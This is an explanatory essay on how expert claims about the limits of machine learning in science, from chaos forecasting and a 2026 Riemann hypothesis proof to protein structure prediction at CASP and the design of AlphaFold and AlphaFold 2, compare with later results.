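# How expert predictions of machine learning's limits in science have compared with results

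## What does it mean to say that machine learning cannot do something in science?

In machine learning, a computer program learns to do a task from examples instead of following rules that a person wrote for that task. Scientists use it to predict the shapes of proteins, forecast the weather and search for mathematical proofs. Experts in these fields have also said what it could not do, or could not do soon. Many of their statements carry dates, so one can compare them with what happened later.

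A recent example comes from mathematics. *Canaries in Technology Mines* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2020) lists the capabilities that 25 experts thought deep learning, the leading branch of machine learning, had yet to achieve. One was "mathematical reasoning", which included finding proofs and following logical deduction. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude, the company's AI system. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers, was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. A day later, users and developers of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, certified that the proof is correct (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

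The experts described what deep learning had not achieved by 2020. That is a much weaker claim than calling something impossible, and a machine's later success does not contradict it. A limit claim is a statement that machine learning cannot do a given scientific task, or cannot do it by a given time or with given methods. Whether a later result disproves a limit claim depends on which of these the speaker meant.

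### Learning from examples and calculating from laws

Most machine learning comes down to reducing a distance, as Carbone (2022), in *When not to use machine learning*, explained to fellow scientists. Suppose that F gives the true answer for each input x: the measured property of a material, say. The model is an adjustable function f_θ, where θ stands for all its internal settings. Training means searching for the settings that bring the model's answers as close as possible to the true ones. With n examples and squared error as the distance, the computer looks for the θ that minimises

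(1/n) × Σ (f_θ(xᵢ) − F(xᵢ))²

In deep learning, f_θ is a neural network, a function with many layers of simple adjustable units. The procedure requires examples, but nobody needs to know why F gives the answers it does.

The older way of predicting starts from a law. For three bodies moving under their mutual gravity, Newton's equations give the acceleration of each body at each moment, and a computer uses them to move the bodies forward in small steps. *Artificial Intelligence, Chaos, Prediction and Understanding in Science* (Sanjuán, 2020) describes a project that combined the two approaches. The researchers calculated many trajectories this way and then trained a deep neural network on them. Over a limited time interval, the network gave accurate solutions up to 100 million times faster than a state-of-the-art solver, but it could not be trained until someone had done the slow calculation.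 Many of the doubts that scientists have raised come from this dependence on examples, because there may be too few of them or a new case may not resemble them.

### Five kinds of limit claim

Someone who calls a task impossible in principle rules out every method, at any date and with any computer. Sanjuán made such a claim in March 2020 when he wrote that chaos theory has shown long-term prediction to be impossible. The reasoning is short. In a chaotic system a small initial error δ₀ grows roughly as δ₀ × e^(t/τ), where τ, the Lyapunov time, is a constant of the system. If a forecaster can tolerate an error of Δ, the forecast stays useful until about

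T = τ × ln(Δ/δ₀)

Measuring the starting state ten times more accurately therefore extends the forecast by only 2.3 Lyapunov times. Sanjuán also reported that the physicist Ed Ott and collaborators had trained a program on data from a chaotic system used to study turbulence, without giving it the equations. It predicted the system eight Lyapunov times ahead, about eight times further than earlier methods, and a hybrid of learning and a physical model reached twelve. By the formula, an initial error grows about 3,000-fold in eight Lyapunov times and about 160,000-fold in twelve, so these are impressive forecasts. They don't refute the impossibility claim, because the horizon is longer but still finite. Refuting it would require finding a mistake in the mathematics or showing that the real system does not meet its assumptions. A claim that names a particular horizon in days is easier to refute,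 because one series of good enough forecasts can prove it wrong.

Other doubts concern resources. Frank Rosenblatt, who designed an early neural network in the late 1950s, warned that with more connections "the burden on a conventional digital computer soon becomes excessive" (quoted in Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2021, *The Great AI Reckoning*). Strictly, only a success with the resources he thought too small would refute him. Instead, computers became enormously faster. His warning was right about the machines he had but has little bearing on those of 2026, and the same goes for doubts that rest on a shortage of data.

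A doubt about present methods leaves open the possibility that better ones will succeed. In *Deep Learning, A critical appraisal*, Marcus (2018) raised ten concerns about deep learning and argued that it "must be supplemented by other techniques" to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine with the breadth of human ability. He had written earlier, in a passage he later quoted and stood by in Nautilus, that deep learning techniques had "no obvious ways of performing logical inferences". The blog post *Deep learning* (2018) summarises a related objection from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, that current approaches could not deal with causation or counterfactuals, which are questions about what would have happened otherwise.

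A system that uses only the criticised methods and still does the task would refute a claim of this kind, but in practice people can argue for a long time about what "only" means. Alpöge's proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code and came out of months of expert-guided work with Claude, according to news reports collected in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Marcus's 2018 sentence does not settle whether this counts as deep learning performing logical inferences on a very large scale, or whether the mathematician and the proof checker are the supplement he asked for.

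Claims with a deadline are easier to settle. In *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, the users clearthis and Caracoa asked whether this would happen before July 2025. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for each of the seven problems in 2000, and only one had been solved when the question was asked. The median answer of 73 forecasters was 1%. A similar betting question, Manifold's *Will an AI System Solve One of the Remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, closed on 1 July with the answer no. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, was proved more than a year after the deadline. Its proof has no bearing on the forecast, which is judged by a resolution criterion, a rule fixed in advance that decides whether a forecast came true. A success before the deadline would have counted against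 the forecast but not refuted it, because 1% allows for a small chance of success.

"Not in my lifetime" is a claim of this sort with a vague deadline. The speaker accepts that the thing can happen but expects it to take decades. If it happens next year, the speaker was badly wrong about the timing, but that doesn't mean he or she thought it impossible. In Scientific American's *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations*, a journalist recalled that experts had once described another of the seven problems, whether the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion can break down, as "centuries beyond their grasp". By the time of the article, mathematicians were naming it as the one likely to be solved first. OpenAI then solved it in 88 hours with 10,000 AI agents, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. The experts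 were off by centuries, but they were estimating how long human mathematicians would need and gave no view about machines.

The mildest doubt is whether anyone can rely on a machine that can do the task. In The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (June 2026), Martin Hairer, a winner of the Fields Medal, said that of course everybody was impressed, but that AI "doesn't always do it right". Other mathematicians in the article found that the tools performed unevenly when they used them and that checking the output took real work. One spectacular success doesn't refute this doubt. That would require a success rate over a set of problems that weren't handpicked, and a measure of how much work it takes to find the errors. It would also require some agreement on how reliable the machine must be, though people who voice this doubt rarely give a figure.

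### What 25 experts named, and where they split

The interviews behind the list of capabilities are a good test of these distinctions. In *Deep limitations?*, Cremer (2021) reported 25 interviews from 2019 and early 2020, before the large language models that made the technology famous. She interviewed eight machine-learning researchers, seven other computer scientists, three philosophers, two cognitive psychologists, two mathematicians, two computational neuroscientists and an engineer. She chose them for the variety of their arguments, so the study cannot show how common any view was. She asked about the limits of deep learning as a route to high-level machine intelligence, which she defined as performing like an average adult on the cognitive tests that matter for economically relevant work.

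The experts named 40 limitations. Cremer and Whittlestone, apparently drawing on the same interviews, explained 34 of them. Some bear directly on science, including detecting causal relations in data, proposing testable hypotheses, learning from small amounts of data, and estimating uncertainty. Commercial systems now routinely do others, such as constructing grammatical sentences and answering open-ended questions about an image. The list also includes "conscious perception", which no result could remove because scientists have no accepted test for it.

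Cremer found that the group divided over scale. The more optimistic interviewees thought that more data and more computing might bring out new skills such as planning, perhaps without any further basic insight. The pessimists, who often argued from what they knew of animal intelligence, thought that essential ideas were missing and that scaling up was infeasible or too inefficient to supply them. Cremer traced the disagreement to five open questions:

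- whether neural networks form abstract representations
- whether their ability to generalise should inspire optimism
- whether they need, and can build, causal models that explain their surroundings
- whether planning will emerge if the training environment is complex enough
- whether a system has to learn by intervening in the real world

Both camps cited the same evidence on these points and read it differently.

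The list is hard to use as a record of what experts thought impossible, because it combines answers to different questions. Cremer asked what deep learning would never be able to do, but in other questions she asked only about its limitations. The list doesn't include names or dates for when each limit might be overcome, so readers can't tell a "never" from a "not yet". Cremer did not try to say which limits were fundamental. She also warned against using the data to estimate progress more than a few years ahead, partly because the meaning of "deep learning", which her interviewees already disagreed about, would change.

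### Doubt with conditions attached

Carbone, who works at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, instead asked when a scientist should not use machine learning. For most of his answers, he gave a condition that the scientist can check before starting.

One condition concerns inverse problems, in which a researcher works backwards from a signal to its source. The models Carbone discusses can only represent functions, which give one output for each input, so they cannot learn to identify the source when two different sources produce the same signal. His example is an imaging method whose detector records a wave's intensity but not its phase. Nobody can confidently recover the phase unless it happens to be correlated with intensity in the system under study. Heavy noise causes a similar problem, because a model cannot learn distinctions that are missing from the data.

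Another condition is that the training data resemble the data the model will be used on. Scientists often train a model on inexpensive simulations and then apply it to experiments. Carbone suggests mixing simulated and experimental data and drawing items at random. If a person can easily tell which set an item came from, the model is likely to fail. He notes that in X-ray absorption work, simulations resemble experiments closely enough to estimate the size of nanoparticles, but much less closely across a wide range of crystal structures. Without enough labelled data from the real setting, nobody can check the model, and Carbone advises against using it in that case.

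These doubts are useful because the reader can see what would change the verdict. His best-known sort of warning, that a model cannot reliably extrapolate, is harder to test. He illustrates it with a few points from the curve sin(4x). A simple neural network fits the curve near the points and goes wrong elsewhere, while a statistical model that assumes a repeating pattern recovers it from a handful of points. He concludes that no model predicts reliably beyond the combination of its data and the prior information its makers gave it. He calls this tautological, and it is, because whenever a model succeeds on something new, one can say that the data or the prior information must have included what it needed. The warning is still useful as practical advice, but no experiment could refute the general statement. An experiment also could not refute his closing remark that science must rely on human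 researchers to supply hypotheses "for the foreseeable future", because that phrase sets no end date.

### Statements made before and after the result

The date of a statement matters as much as its wording. An advance statement is a dated statement about what will or can happen, made by someone who does not yet know the result. The 1% on Metaculus is an advance statement, so it is direct evidence of what those 73 people expected. A retrospective statement comes after the result and describes what people had expected before it. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) wrote that many things in present-day AI "would have been considered impossible one generation ago". That may well be true of some of them, but without a named doubter, task or year, the claim can't be checked. In *The limitations of deep learning*, a post on the blog of the Keras software library, François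 Chollet wrote that ten years earlier "no one expected" such results on machine perception from such simple models, though the people building neural networks at the time presumably expected something from them.

Retrospective statements deserve less weight, even from honest speakers, because people who know an outcome tend to misremember how likely it had seemed, an effect called hindsight bias. The "centuries" remark in Scientific American is only partly retrospective. The journalist was recalling old conversations after expert opinion had shifted but before the problem was solved, so knowledge of the result could not have affected the memory.

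Expectations have also been both too high and too low. Carbone blames the "AI winters", the periods when funding for the field dried up, on wildly inflated hopes. According to *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, researchers had long been predicting that deep learning would make various professions obsolete and that self-driving cars were imminent, but neither had happened at the time of writing. The same essay grants that deep learning has proved sceptics wrong before, but adds that this does not predict the future.

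People can revise a prediction up or down without changing its date. Sometimes the conditions change, as when the three-body network did well within a bounded stretch of time. Sometimes people change the task. For the Riemann hypothesis, the task had always been to find a proof, and everyone assumed that a proof would also show mathematicians why the hypothesis is true. The proof of November 2026 came with no human-readable paper; Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Torres observed that the checks establish that the code proves the statement but do not explain the proof. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose reaction Torres also collected, expects distilling the ideas to take years.

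## What did structural biologists expect of structure prediction before 2018?

Biologists have tried since the 1960s to calculate a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. They have tested their methods in public every two years since 1994, so the field has a long series of results to compare with what its experts wrote.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 kinds. The order of the amino acids is the protein's sequence, and each position in the chain is called a residue. In water the chain folds into a particular three-dimensional structure, which largely determines what the protein does in a cell. By the early 1990s laboratories could read sequences quickly, but measuring a structure, often by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein, still took a long time. Unger and Moult (1993), in *Finding the lowest free energy conformation of a protein is an NP-hard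 problem*, reported that hundreds of structures were known, compared with tens of thousands of sequences.

The biochemist Christian Anfinsen gave his colleagues a reason to think that a computer could predict a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence. In experiments around 1961, he and his co-workers unfolded a small protein, ribonuclease, and found that it folded back into its working shape when they restored normal conditions. The sequence therefore had to contain all the information the chain needs to fold. Anfinsen hypothesized that, at least for small proteins, the natural structure is the one with the lowest free energy, or the most stable one. In machine-learning terms, there is a true function from sequence to structure, and a model could in principle learn it.

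### Levinthal's argument is about search

Trying every arrangement of the chain and keeping the most stable is the obvious way to use Anfinsen's hypothesis, but it would take far too long. If each residue can take only two positions, a chain of 100 residues has 2^100 arrangements, or about 1.3 × 10^30, the minimum given by Encyclopedia.pub, an online reference work. At 10^−11 seconds per arrangement, the search would take about 400 billion years, roughly 30 times the age of the universe. The chemist Martin Karplus (1997) assumed the same speed but 10^70 arrangements, roughly five positions per residue, and calculated that the search would take 10^52 years.

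The argument goes back to the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal. In *How to Fold Graciously* (1969), the notes of a talk, he estimated that a protein of 150 residues has 10^300 possible configurations. Since proteins fold in seconds, he reckoned that one could pass through at most about 10^8 of them. He concluded that proteins do not fold by searching through configurations, and thought instead that short stretches of the chain quickly form stable local structures that guide the rest.

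Levinthal had come to this question while trying to predict structures by computer, and he hoped that X-ray data would eventually show which local interactions matter most. He ruled out exhaustive search, for both proteins and computers. He did not say that prediction was impossible, and his numbers don't imply that it is.

A chain needs surprisingly little guidance. Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi (1992), in *Levinthal's paradox*, gave locally wrong positions a small energy penalty, a few times the thermal energy kT, and the search time in their model fell to a biologically realistic one. A rough calculation shows why. Give each residue one right position and two wrong ones, each of which costs an energy U. The effective number of positions per residue is then

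1 + 2 × e^(−U/kT)

Without an energy penalty for incorrect arrangements, each residue has 3 possible arrangements, so 100 residues have 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47. A penalty of 2kT reduces the effective number per residue to about 1.27 and the total to about 2.5 × 10^10. Trying them all at 10^−11 seconds each would take about a quarter of a second.

A huge number of candidates does not make a problem hard for a computer either. In *Computational Complexity of a Problem in Molecular-Structure Prediction*, Ngo and Marks (1991) called it a fallacy to assume otherwise and gave an example. In a network of points joined by lines, a fast method credited to Leonhard Euler finds a route that uses every line exactly once. Nobody knows a fast method for finding a round trip that visits every point exactly once. The number of candidate routes grows exponentially with the size of the network in both cases.

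### The hardness proofs

Ngo and Marks turned to computer science for a sounder argument. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also yield fast methods for a large family of other problems that no one has been able to solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. A method is "fast" if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, n. Unger and Moult gave an example with n = 100 and one step per microsecond, in which n^5 steps take less than three hours and 2^n steps take about 10^16 years.

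For their own proof, Unger and Moult reduced the protein to a string of beads on a cubic grid, with at most one bead in each cell and consecutive beads in neighbouring cells. The energy is a sum over pairs of beads,

E = Σ cᵢⱼ × g(rᵢ − rⱼ)

where rᵢ is the position of bead i, cᵢⱼ the strength of the interaction between beads i and j, and g a function of the distance between them. They then took a problem that computer scientists had already shown to be hard: putting n items in a row so that strongly connected items lie close together. They turned each item into a bead and inserted 3n + 2 neutral beads between consecutive items, which made the chain long enough to link the items in any order. They chose g so that any item outside the row would make the energy too high. To find the best fold of this chain is to find the best order of the items, so a fast method for folding would solve the ordering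 problem too.

Ngo and Marks proved a similar result for idealised carbon chains, as did Fraenkel (1993), in *Complexity of Protein Folding*, for models in two and three dimensions. In a popular simplified model, amino acids are either water-repelling or water-attracting, and the best fold has the most contacts between water-repelling ones. Crescenzi, Goldman and colleagues (1998), in *On the Complexity of Protein Folding*, proved that finding the best fold is hard on a flat grid, and Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved the same for a cubic grid that year.

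All these proofs concern the worst case. If the common belief about NP-hard problems is right, every fast method must fail on some chains. But the chains in the proofs are built to encode puzzles, and natural proteins need not resemble them. Ngo and Marks themselves concluded that a method could be efficient for proteins if it exploited properties that their artificial chains lack.

Unger and Moult added that the same limit applies to the molecule itself, because a simulation of the forces between all its atoms needs only a polynomial number of steps for each moment it covers. Yet real proteins fold in seconds, which weakens the proofs as an argument against computers. Either proteins are easy cases, or they settle into a structure that is stable but not the most stable. Unger and Moult thought that evolution would tend to make them easy cases, because selection removes mutations that destabilise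 the working structure but not those that destabilise its rivals.

A model trained on natural proteins is even less constrained, because it only has to come close to the measured structure for the kinds of protein it is used on, rather than find the lowest energy. Its users can also tolerate some failures. The proofs do not apply to that task, though they give some reason to expect difficulty with artificial sequences.

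### How CASP keeps score

A year after Moult's proof appeared, he and others founded the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, or CASP, according to *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction*. CASP is a blind test, so competitors submit their predictions without knowing the answers. Every two years the organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories are about to determine or have not yet made public. They release the sequences, and research groups typically have three weeks to submit up to five models of each target. Assessors then compare the models with the measured structures. The 2016 round drew nearly 100 groups and more than 50,000 models of 82 targets, according to CASP's *13th Community Wide Experiment*. The organisers choose difficult targets, and a newly measured structure picked at random would on average be easier to predict than most of them,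 according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*.

The main score is the global distance test, or GDT, which runs from 0 to 100. A program lays the model over the measured structure and looks at one carbon atom in each residue. It finds the percentage of these atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions and averages the four figures:

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

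An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, a little shorter than a bond between two carbon atoms. If 40% of the atoms are within 1 ångström, 60% within 2, 80% within 4 and 95% within 8, the score is about 69. A model that is accurate in some places and badly wrong in others still gets credit for the accurate parts, which a simple average of the errors would hide.

Largely random models score around 20, according to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*. In models that score above 50, the chain usually follows the right overall course, as Kryshtafovych, Monastyrskyy and colleagues (2018) noted in *Evaluation of the template-based modeling in CASP12*. The side chains, the parts that distinguish one amino acid from another, begin to look right above 80, according to a rule of thumb on the protein informatics blog BLOPIG.

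A score of 100 is unrealistic because the measured structures contain errors too. Parts of a protein move, and packing it into a crystal can bend it slightly. Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition* describes a model that scores above 90 as within the margins of error of experimental methods, and CASP counts such models as competitive with experiment. This convention concerns the overall path of the protein chain, so a model can score above 90 and still have an atom out of place in the pocket where a drug would bind.

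### Two decades of scores

The hardest targets are those with no recognisable relative among the known structures. In 1996 even the best models of these targets scored below 20. Our World in Data's *Protein folding prediction accuracy* charts the best team's median score on them in each round. AIhub's *AlphaFold advances protein folding research* (2020) gives the best score in 2016 as around 40, apparently on the same basis. CASP's own summary gives 52.9 for that year, but it averages the best models that any team submitted. *Blind testing cross-linking/mass spectrometry under the auspices of the 11th critical assessment*, which describes a trial on hard targets in the 2014 round, gives an intermediate figure.

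| Year | GDT | What the figure measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 47 | all targets, highest median | Guinness World Records |
| 2002 | about 60 | all targets, highest median | Guinness World Records |
| 2014 | 40.9 | hard targets in one trial, best of five models, 19 groups | *Blind testing cross-linking/mass spectrometry* |
| 2016 | about 40 | hardest targets, apparently the best team's median | AIhub |
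| 2016 | 52.9 | hard targets, average of the best models from any team | CASP |

The table should not be read as a single curve. Abriata and Dal Peraro cautioned in *Assessment of FM and FM/TBM modeling in CASP13* that even the exact definition of the hard category might vary from year to year. The plateau is clearest for all targets combined, where the best median rose to about 60 by 2002 and then stagnated. For proteins with known relatives, Kryshtafovych and colleagues also found overall accuracy "largely unchanged" from 2002 until 2016. Predictions for hard targets improved steadily, but mainly for proteins of 120 residues or fewer, according to CASP's summary.

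### Where the progress came from

Much of the early improvement came from templates. If biologists have measured the structure of a related protein, a modeller can copy its fold and adjust the parts that differ. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* reports that better search programs found ever more distant relatives, while physics-based methods worked for some small proteins but did not scale to larger ones. Kryshtafovych and colleagues looked at targets that shared less than 20% of their sequence with any known structure. The share of these targets with a model that scored above 50 rose from 15% in the first four rounds to 56% in the three rounds from 2012 to 2016.

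Fragment assembly doesn't need a complete template. The program takes short pieces of known structures whose sequences resemble parts of the target and combines them in many ways to find a compact, low-energy structure. This greatly shrinks Levinthal's search and relies on his idea that local stretches of a chain have preferred shapes. According to CASP, the first reasonable model made without a template probably came in its fourth round, in 2000.

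Coevolution helped predict the structures of longer chains. Two residues far apart in the sequence can touch in the folded protein. If one mutates, a matching change in the other may preserve the fit, so the two tend to change together as the protein evolves. A computer can line up the sequences of many related proteins and look for positions that vary together. Early attempts were unreliable because correlations also arise indirectly. If residue A touches B and B touches C, then A and C will seem linked even when they are far apart. Around 2010 several groups adopted statistical methods that separate direct links from indirect ones.

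At first the improvement was hard to see. Some entrants in the 2012 round of CASP already used deep neural networks, but *A study and benchmark of DNcon* reported that, on hard targets, only 21 to 26% of the distant contacts that the best methods rated most likely were correct. In 2014 the biochemist David Baker's group used predicted contacts to model a protein of 256 residues without a template, with an average error of about 3.6 ångströms. The group's automatic server, which did not use those contacts, had an error of 11.6 ångströms. According to CASP, the precision of the best contact predictor rose from 27% in 2014 to 47% in 2016, when 26 methods beat the best one of 2014. One of the strong performers in 2016, a server that Buchan and Jones built around a neural network, reached 43%. Machine learning was therefore an established part of the field, and its measured results were improving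 rapidly, two years before DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold first took part.

### What experts put in writing

An early prediction about the limits of neural networks concerned a simpler task, secondary structure prediction, or deciding whether each residue belongs to a helix, a strand or neither. In 1988 Ning Qian and Terrence Sejnowski trained a network on short windows of sequence and got 64.3% of residues right. They concluded that no method using only local information in the sequence was likely to do much better on proteins unrelated to the training examples. Five years later Burkhard Rost and Chris Sander passed 70% by giving a network the aligned sequences of related proteins. Their result was consistent with the earlier conclusion, because the alignments supplied information that a single sequence lacks. But it showed that "about 65%", without the condition attached to it, was a misleading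 guide to what neural networks could achieve.

Ngo and Marks reported that researchers had "widely inferred", from the size of the search space and years of failure, that the folding problem was intractable. They replied that this was, strictly speaking, "merely an opinion". Their remark is good evidence of pessimism in 1991, since they wrote it long before the outcome. But the pessimism was about an algorithm guaranteed to be fast and correct for every input, and biologists could do without that guarantee.

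Unger and Moult described the general problem as "still beyond our capabilities" and noted that nobody had reproduced a structure by calculation alone. They also advised that prediction algorithms must in essence mimic the pathway by which real proteins fold. This claimed limit on methods went further than their proof, which excludes only a universal algorithm. It already looked wrong by 2016, because neither templates nor coevolution follows a protein through the steps of folding.

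Argos and Abagyan (1994), in *The protein folding problem*, called it "computationally impossible" to test all atomic conformations, and in the same sentence called for methods that sample only a few. Fischer, Heinze and colleagues (2016), in *CASP11*, wrote that structure prediction "remains an unsolved problem", which was true at the time but was not a prediction. In the 2014 trial on hard targets, the organisers gave groups laboratory data about which residues lie near each other, and the average score of their best models rose only from 40.9 to 42.0. One explanation in the paper was that the proteins were too difficult for the methods of the time, even with accurate data of this kind.

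None of these authors wrote that prediction was impossible, and none named a year by which it would or would not succeed. These few technical papers can't rule out that some researchers thought it was impossible, since researchers seldom put pessimistic opinions in a methods paper. But the claim that biologists considered the problem impossible needs a document that shows they did, and neither Levinthal's talk nor the hardness proofs show this.

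Hopeful statements were just as cautious. Kryshtafovych and colleagues expected modelling from templates to apply to more and more proteins, because proteins seem to have a limited number of folds and laboratories kept adding structures to the database. The organisers expected little of the 2016 round. Recent progress with templates had been so slow that they appointed no independent assessor for that category, and CASP's own staff and organisers did the analysis. In a paper published in March 2018, they reported under the heading "Any progress? Yes, finally" that accuracy had improved more in two years than in the previous ten.

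## What did AlphaFold do at CASP, and which doubts did it overturn?

DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, first entered CASP in 2018. Its system, AlphaFold, came first among 98 research groups. CASP scores most proteins by domain, meaning a stretch of the chain that folds into its own compact unit. Senior (2020) reported that AlphaFold modelled 24 of the 43 hardest domains well, with a template modelling score of at least 0.7, compared with 14 for the next best group. The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the overall shapes match.

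AlphaFold's lead was unusually large for CASP, but it had the best model for only about a third of the targets, according to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*. Other groups were also improving quickly. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019) found that the precision of the best contact predictions had risen from 47% to 70% in two years, and that several groups did about equally well. The best models of hard targets now typically scored above 60.

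### From contacts to distances

Most earlier programs predicted only whether two residues touch. AlphaFold's neural network predicted how far apart they are, giving a probability to each of many ranges of distance. DeepMind then turned these probabilities into an energy for the whole protein. In simplified form, for a structure in which residues i and j are a distance dᵢⱼ apart,

E = −Σ ln( p(dᵢⱼ) / p₀(dᵢⱼ) )

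where p is the network's probability for that distance and p₀ is a learned baseline. Suppose the baseline is 5%. If the network gives the distance a probability of 50%, the pair lowers the energy by 2.3, and if it gives 1%, the pair raises the energy by 1.6. The program added a conventional physical energy and then adjusted the structure in small steps, always in the direction that lowered the total.

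The method avoided most of the search that Levinthal had worried about, because the energy surface was smooth enough that following it downhill led to a good structure. DeepMind had not expected this. Its team began with fragment assembly and discovered only halfway through the competition that they could do without it (AlQuraishi, 2018, *AlphaFold @ CASP13*). Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist, had entered his own neural network that year and done badly.

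Academic groups had come close to the same method. Jinbo Xu had published a distance-predicting network a few weeks before the results, but he used only the most likely distance for each pair of residues and a simple folding program. Yang Zhang's group, which came second, had a much better folding program but still used contacts rather than distances. AlQuraishi thought a combination of their methods might have rivalled AlphaFold. He guessed that about half of DeepMind's advantage came from simple ideas and half from engineering.

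### A date for the solution

AlQuraishi's essay is also the most useful prediction for the next round, because he wrote it just after the 2018 meeting and included numbers. He calculated that AlphaFold's gain over the previous round was about 1.8 times the recent average. If that pace continued, he wrote, the mean score would reach about 85 in perhaps two more rounds, or four years, and the problem of predicting a protein's overall shape could then be called solved. But he saw no real reason to expect the pace to continue without new ideas, since laboratories were not producing new structures at an increasing rate. He also suspected that people had left the meeting a little too optimistic.

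He was more doubtful about other parts of the problem. Methods that rely on families of related proteins could reveal little about one particular sequence, such as that of a mutated or artificially designed protein, and he thought a solution to this might be 20 years away. He saw no clear progress towards the accuracy that drug designers need, about 1 ångström in the pocket where a drug binds. He also thought the question of how a protein folds was still very far from solved.

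The CASP organisers, Kryshtafovych and colleagues, made a similar distinction in October 2019. They wrote that the new methods had "essentially solved" the prediction of overall shape for single chains with at least a few dozen known relatives, but that the field was "still a long way from the accuracy of X-ray structures". They did not predict when it would reach that accuracy.

Results from CASP's separate refinement contest, in which groups try to improve an approximate model they are given, supported their caution. *Evaluation of model refinement in CASP13* (Read, Sammito and colleagues, 2019) found that only 7 of 32 groups did better than they would have by returning the model unchanged. The successful groups used physical force fields and simulated the motion of the atoms. It was reasonable to infer that the last few ångströms of error would be slow to remove and that removing them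 would require physics.

### How AlphaFold 2 works

DeepMind replaced almost the whole system for the 2020 round. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the new version, commonly called AlphaFold 2.

AlphaFold 2 first searches databases for sequences related to the target protein and aligns them in a table with one row per sequence and one column per residue. Earlier methods reduced this table to statistics about how strongly each pair of positions varies together, and passed only those to the network. AlphaFold 2 works on the sequences themselves, so it can in principle ignore irrelevant ones and pick up patterns that involve more than two positions. When the team removed the two main collections of sequences from environmental samples such as soil, the average CASP score fell by 6.1 points, mostly because predictions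 for a few targets became much worse.

A second table, the pair representation, has a row and a column for every residue. The cell for residues i and j holds a list of numbers that describe how the two are related. The network learns during training what to store there. The geometry of any templates the program has found also goes into this table.

Next come 48 blocks of calculation that refine both tables. They rely mainly on attention, an operation that updates each item by taking a weighted average over other items:

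new value of i = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × vⱼ

Here vⱼ is the information from item j. The weights wᵢⱼ add up to 1, and the network recalculates them for each protein. The first AlphaFold used convolutions, which combine neighbouring cells of a table. Attention can connect any two positions in one step, which suits proteins because residues far apart in the sequence often touch.

In every block, the alignment updates the pair table, and the pair table influences how much weight each part of the alignment gets. The pair table also has to describe a structure that can exist in three dimensions. If residue A is 5 ångströms from residue B, and B is 5 from C, A and C cannot be 20 apart. The blocks therefore update the cell for two residues using their relations to every third residue. Earlier networks could predict sets of distances that no real structure could satisfy, and a separate program then had to find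 a compromise.

The structure module turns the tables into coordinates. It treats each residue as a rigid piece that can move and rotate freely, and all the pieces start at the same point with the same orientation. The pieces don't have to stay joined while they move, so AlphaFold 2 can correct all parts of the protein at once. A program that keeps the chain intact has trouble correcting a piece in the middle, because everything attached to it has to move too. Training pushes AlphaFold 2 to join the pieces properly at the end.

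During training, the network receives a penalty for errors in the finished structure:

error = average over all i and k of min(c, |xᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ − yᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾|)

Here xᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the predicted position of atom i as seen from residue k, yᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is its true position from the same residue, and c is a cap that stops a few huge errors from dominating. This measure distinguishes a protein from its mirror image, which distances alone cannot do. Because the penalty applies to the final coordinates, training adjusts every earlier step to improve them. AlQuraishi's 2018 network was also trained end to end, but its poor result gave little indication of how well the idea would work with full alignments.

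The program then feeds its output back through the same network several times, which DeepMind calls recycling. This means it can correct its own mistakes, which most entrants in the refinement contest had failed to do with the models they were given. To see how a prediction develops, the team extracted an intermediate structure after each of the network's 48 blocks on each of four passes, for a total of 192 structures. For a bacterial transport protein called LmrP, the network had the right fold of both domains after a few blocks. For ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes Covid-19, it kept rearranging the pieces almost to the end.

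AlphaFold 2 gives each residue a confidence score from 0 to 100, which estimates how accurately it has placed the residue relative to its surroundings. Across 10,795 recently measured chains, the correlation between average confidence and true accuracy was 0.76. Judging models had been difficult. In 2020 the CASP community modelled ten Covid-19 virus proteins and used specialised programs to choose the best models. When laboratories later measured two of the structures, DeepMind's models were by far the most accurate, but only one program had ranked a DeepMind model first, and for only one protein.

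DeepMind also made better use of limited data, which AlQuraishi had named as an obstacle. It trained a first version of the system on measured structures released up to April 2018 and used it to predict about 350,000 more. It then trained a new network from scratch on a mix of measured structures and the first version's more confident predictions.

### The 2020 result

The fourteenth round of CASP ran from May to July 2020, and 97 research groups entered 215 methods. The organisers divided the proteins into 96 units for scoring, while DeepMind counted 92 domains. *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median GDT of 92.4 for AlphaFold 2. The system scored above 90 on 58 of the 92 domains and above 70 on 87. DeepMind's November 2020 announcement gave a median of 87.0 for the hardest class of proteins.

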